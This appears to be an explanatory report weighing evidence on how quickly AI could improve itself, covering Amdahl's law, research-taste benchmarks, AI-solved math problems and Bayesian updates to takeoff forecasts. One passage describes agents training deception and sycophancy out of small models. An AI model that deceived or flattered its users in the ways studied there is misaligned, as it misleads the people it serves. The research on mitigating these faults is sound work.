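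The gain may also reach only part of the research. A formula known as Amdahl's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) and *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) both apply to work with AI, gives the effect on the whole:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the work that got faster, and s is how many times faster that work became. Suppose reflection doubles an AI system's speed on one-third of research work. In a six-month project, that work now takes one month instead of two, and the other four months are unchanged. The project takes five months, so it is only 1.2 times as fast. Even if the system did that work instantly, the project would still take four months, making it 1.5 times as fast.

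If the system's speed on that third doubles again and again, the overall speed-up rises from 1.2 to 1.33, 1.41 and 1.45, but never reaches 1.5. Progress on research as a whole levels off even though the narrow skill keeps growing exponentially. Wider transfer would help much more, because doubling the speed of two-thirds of the work speeds up the project 1.5 times, as much as doing one-third of it instantly.

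Amdahl's law can underestimate the gains, because it assumes that the project still needs the same mix of work. If AI makes experiments much easier to set up, researchers might run many more of them and spend less time deciding which to run. Tadepalli's model includes this kind of substitution. Without substitution, unlimited AI labour on a third of research tasks raises total output to at most 1.5 times its original level, as in Amdahl's law. With the amount that Tadepalli assumes in the main calculation, the maximum is about 2.8 times.

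Either way, there is a ceiling until AI can do more of the tasks. But in Tadepalli's model, taking on more tasks isn't enough to sustain acceleration, because a fixed amount of computing power then has to cover more work. AI also has to become more efficient, and its versatility and efficiency must both improve fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, similarly finds that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back progress.

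### When a narrow skill is enough

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which contribute to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones appear in its condition for self-sustaining acceleration. A system's gains in AI research can therefore compound even if it gets no better at law or medicine.

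Progress in other fields would then depend on how much they benefit from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data could hold some of them back. An explosion on a narrow measure could even run to completion without making a system broadly capable. One of Ord's examples is the average time between mistakes on a certain kind of task, which becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes. The system might still be poor at other tasks or inefficient at this one.

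AI research is narrower than the whole economy, but it still includes work as different as speeding up code and inventing new network designs. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at some of this work than the rest, and they describe how this could produce a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. As the computing power needed for that process approaches zero, overall efficiency doubles. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Some parts of the work also have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

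The biggest gains will probably come where results are easy to check. A developer can quickly measure whether a change makes a model run faster, but may need a large training run to find out whether a new design is better. If practice at speeding up models doesn't make an AI better at designing them, developers will have to find another way to train that skill, or leave design to people.

In a METR note (2026), two of the same researchers list reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including skills that help with only some algorithms and shortages of data and computing power. They don't find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

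## How much takeoff forecasts should change

People who forecast a fast takeoff don't all have the same kind of self-improvement in mind. At least three are possible:

- Unaided reflection, in which a system improves by criticising its own work, with no outside information.
- Reflection with verifiers, in which it also receives results from tests, proof checkers or other reliable checks.
- Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of a whole laboratory, including experiments, the training of new models and the use of a great deal of computing power.

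The evidence on transfer matters most for unaided reflection, because a system working alone must detect its own mistakes in subjects where it has had no feedback on its answers. A system with verifiers depends less on transfer, because it can train separately on each subject where its answers can be checked. Automated research depends least on transfer, since a laboratory can train the next model on whatever the current one lacks.

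The best-known forecasts rely mainly on automated research. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a news analysis from July 2026, describes the sequence in the AI 2027 scenario. AI first becomes good enough at coding and research to take over its own development. It then generates data and practice environments for its successors, and finally finds a way to learn as efficiently as a person does. None of these steps requires a model to improve by rereading its own answers.

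### How well AI systems choose experiments

AI researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to pick worthwhile problems, design good experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well 20 models design experiments and interpret results, using eight open-ended problems of the kind that AI laboratories work on. The model describes an experiment, a fixed coding agent writes the code, runs it on a single processor and reports the results, and the model then decides what to try next, with 40 hours of processor time in total. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt set the standard.

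The main measure compares how quickly the two reach the same score:

compute multiplier = processor time the expert needs / processor time the model needs

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the expert's processor time. An attempt cost about $280, versus about $9,100 for a person. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

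The models' final scores have risen more slowly relative to the expert's, doubling every 14.6 months since 2023 with no significant acceleration. Both trends can be right because returns usually diminish within a project. If an expert spends the second 20 hours gaining the last few points, a model that is only slightly better can reach the same score in half the time. Efficient experiments shorten each round of self-improvement, but the slower trend is a better guide to how much more a model can find with a given budget.

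The problems also came with a clear score, which much of AI research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four problems, either drop could be due to chance, and the experts used for comparison could see their scores. Both multipliers fell by slightly more than half, so a missing score may lower performance without slowing the trend.

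In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, none of the 540 classified model solutions contained a component new to the research literature, but none of the human solutions did either. The problems may not have called for invention, in which case the result is not a sign that models only recombine known methods.

In a side experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn isolated something close to reflection by making Opus 5 keep thinking while its experiments ran, instead of waiting for the results. The model began to make numerical predictions and to set conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its efficiency rose about 1.4 times, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no gain, and the total cost rose by 53%. At the recent rate of progress, waiting six weeks for a better model would have brought the same improvement.

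### Research with a score to climb

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI agents could train faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) out of small language models. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of ten faults for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received the model's scores on three to five safety tests and recorded the result in a memory file. The agents therefore had a verifier to guide their reflection and could run a modest number of experiments.

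For every fault, the top-scoring method also worked on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents optimised for only one safety test, their methods did not generalise. Varied practice seems to matter for automated researchers too, and here people supplied the variety by choosing the tests.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the researchers. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The comparison is therefore good evidence for the value of testing many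 ideas quickly, but much weaker evidence that the agents had better ideas. However, starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

### What the mathematics results add

Mathematics shows how far AI can get in a subject where a program can check the answers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best year produced four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI does more than find exceptions to other people's conjectures.

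*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an October release from OpenAI, whose model attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372, or about 9%, though some results covered only special cases. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a program that checks every step.

These results refute any claim that AI must level off at the human level in a subject it can practise and check. They provide less evidence about reflection, because outsiders can't tell how many of them depended on the model criticising its own drafts. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. Skill at proofs also might not carry over to designing AI systems, because no proof checker can determine which of two network designs is better.

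### How fast the underlying models are improving

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI recently published the loss of 13 of its models on code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

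Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with a curve from his own company. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The loss also does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

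People and AI systems made this progress together, and the curves don't show how much the AI contributed. A pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gives a partial answer. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with the help of a randomly assigned model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment covered only one task, whose result is quick to measure.

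AI companies have better evidence, but forecasters can't see most of it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even people who had seen that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

Past progress in algorithms may also overstate what a laboratory could achieve with a fixed amount of computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient but makes runs 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. If computing power stopped growing, methods like this would stop becoming more valuable. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects this to slow an explosion only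 slightly, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the size of their training runs changes little in that time.

### Choosing what to work on

An automated laboratory would also have to decide which problems to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one was clearly preferred. They estimate that another researcher would agree with 77% of these preferences. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with 60%.

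With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general agent tests. Models that have improved rapidly at running experiments therefore show no clear improvement at this kind of judgement.

The test is limited because it measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, when the two proposals answered different questions. When they answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal stuck to the question.

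Other studies find a similar contrast between designing a study and choosing its subject. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models design better studies than a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched people on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. But this method rewards models for predicting what researchers will do, so a good idea that nobody pursued would count against them.

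A theory of shared elements would explain the contrast if models have practiced scored tasks far more than choosing problems. Alternatively, choosing problems may be harder to measure, so real progress doesn't show up in the tests. Either explanation would make the skill difficult to train directly.

Tests of whole jobs also give reasons for caution. Epoch AI, a research group, built a test of innovation in AI research, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports that the early answer is "No". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a separate test on real tasks from Epoch's own work, in which none of six models met the standard the group expects of its employees.

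### The bottlenecks that sceptics expect

In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models now help build their successors, but expects three kinds of friction to make progress look more linear than exponential.

The first is that AI can automate only narrow research. Agents are good at improving a single measure, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once, and Lambert thinks the best researchers stand out by making many ideas work together. The automated alignment researchers partly answer this, since they improved scores on several safety tests at once without noticeably harming general ability. However, they worked on small models and used tests that people had selected.

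Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents in parallel. Similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and someone who can direct four agents may have no useful work for 400. Finally, people will still decide who gets computing power, and Lambert expects the office politics involved to slow progress slightly. Both limits would slow a takeoff even if every skill transferred perfectly, so a forecaster should count them separately from the evidence on transfer.

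In Transformer's article on a shortage of data, Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that AI research consists of many skills that people learn from experience and seldom write down, from designing experiments to running huge computing clusters and making chips. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described what they were doing, Reed suspects that it would take months to gather enough recordings to begin, and that the first attempt to train on them would fail. Delays like these could stretch a takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, says that this work already depends on a few experts.

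Davidson answers that AI could find a much better way of learning. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, far less than a self-driving system needs, so learning from little data must be possible. However, the teenager also has years of experience of seeing and moving. Legal skill wouldn't have to transfer to medicine, as long as the same efficient learning method worked for both.

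Transfer matters most in this part of the debate, because Davidson's argument depends on a learning method carrying over from digital practice to the rest of the world. The meta agents that helped in a new subject are a little evidence for this, but their own task, editing code, had hardly changed. Nobody has yet tested whether a learning algorithm that an AI system invented for itself works across subjects as different as law and chip manufacture. Even if such an algorithm did, Reed's objection would still hold wherever the necessary data don't exist yet.

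### What forecasters now expect

Five forecasts that three people made in November 2026 show how much the events in question differ:

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | 25 November | "Minimal AGI" before 2028 | Over 50%, provisionally 65% |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | 13 November | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
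| Dwarkesh Patel | 13 November | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | 27 November | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
| Ege Erdil | 27 November | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Legg's estimate, which the news site Digg reported, is about when minimal AGI (artificial general intelligence) will arrive. Legg has used that term to mean a system that can do the sorts of thinking people typically can. Such a system could arrive in 2027 and be followed by a slow takeoff, so evidence about compounding hardly affects his forecast.

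Patel had earlier predicted that superintelligence was most of a decade away. "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" gives the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason he changed his forecast. Because this argument relies on success with verifiers, it supports the forecast about AI researchers only as far as research resembles mathematics, and the forecast about every field requires a further inference. Erdil gave the lower estimate in a debate that Patel published. The gap between a 20% chance before 2029 and a median of 2040 allows for a long period in which AI is very capable but people still do much of the work.

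Jaffe and Sherburn applied their results to the AI Futures Model, a simulation by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In some runs, better research taste alone is enough to make each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last. With Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026, this happens in 51% of runs. With the trend from TasteVal, it happens in 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028.

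Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes the trend will continue and the parts of taste they didn't measure, such as choosing problems, will improve just as fast. The second assumption is about transfer, and the results from TASTE count against it. They also applied the trend to Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining progress. The condition holds over most of the plausible range of settings if AI runs the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending still goes to people, it holds only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

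### An illustrative update

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a forecast should move:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a fast takeoff is coming, divided by its probability if one isn't. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from matching the best human AI researchers to far surpassing them within a year. Suppose also that the forecast relies entirely on unaided reflection. The forecaster should then have expected models to keep improving as they revised their answers, and to recognise their mistakes in new subjects. Most studies found that the gains from revision soon level off and that the ability to recognise mistakes largely doesn't carry over to new subjects. If such findings are four times as likely without a fast takeoff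 as with one, the forecaster should divide the odds of a fast takeoff by four, from 3 to 7 (about 0.43) to about 0.11. This lowers the probability from 30% to about 10%.

Most forecasts give unaided reflection a much smaller role. Let *w* be the share of the original 30% that depends on it, and suppose the evidence is neutral about every other route. Then:

likelihood ratio = 0.25 × *w* + 1 × (1 − *w*)

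| Share that depends on unaided reflection | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.63 | 21% |
| 20% | 0.85 | 27% |
| 10% | 0.93 | 28% |

If a forecaster attributes 10% of the probability of a fast takeoff to unaided reflection, even proof that this route can never produce one would lower the probability only to 28%. The share a forecaster assigns to this route therefore matters much more than the exact strength of the evidence.

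The evidence also counts somewhat against the other routes, since skills that agents write often fail on new tasks and gains from scaffolds level off when the model stays the same. Suppose the forecaster gives unaided reflection a share of 10%, reflection with verifiers 30% and automated research 60%, with likelihood ratios of 0.25, 0.7 and 0.9. The combined ratio is 0.025 + 0.21 + 0.54, or about 0.78, which lowers the probability from 30% to 25%.

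Even the drop from 30% to 25% may be too large. A forecaster who already knew that models struggle to correct themselves has included some of this evidence in the 30% and shouldn't count it again. The brain-training trials deserve little weight of their own, because people and AI systems can change in such different ways. The forecaster also needs a likelihood ratio for the recent evidence of fast progress. If the results on experiments, mathematics and pretraining loss are twice as likely when a fast takeoff is coming as when one isn't, they raise the 25% to 40%, above the original 30%.

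Transfer should have more influence on forecasts of how broad the resulting abilities will be. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that, within a year of matching the best AI researchers, AI will match the best experts in every other field. Suppose also that narrow gains from training are half as likely if that forecast is right as if it is wrong (a likelihood ratio of 0.5). Observing narrow gains would then lower the probability to 33%. Developers could still reach the same breadth by training AI on one field after another, but some of the feedback in fields such as medicine takes years to arrive.
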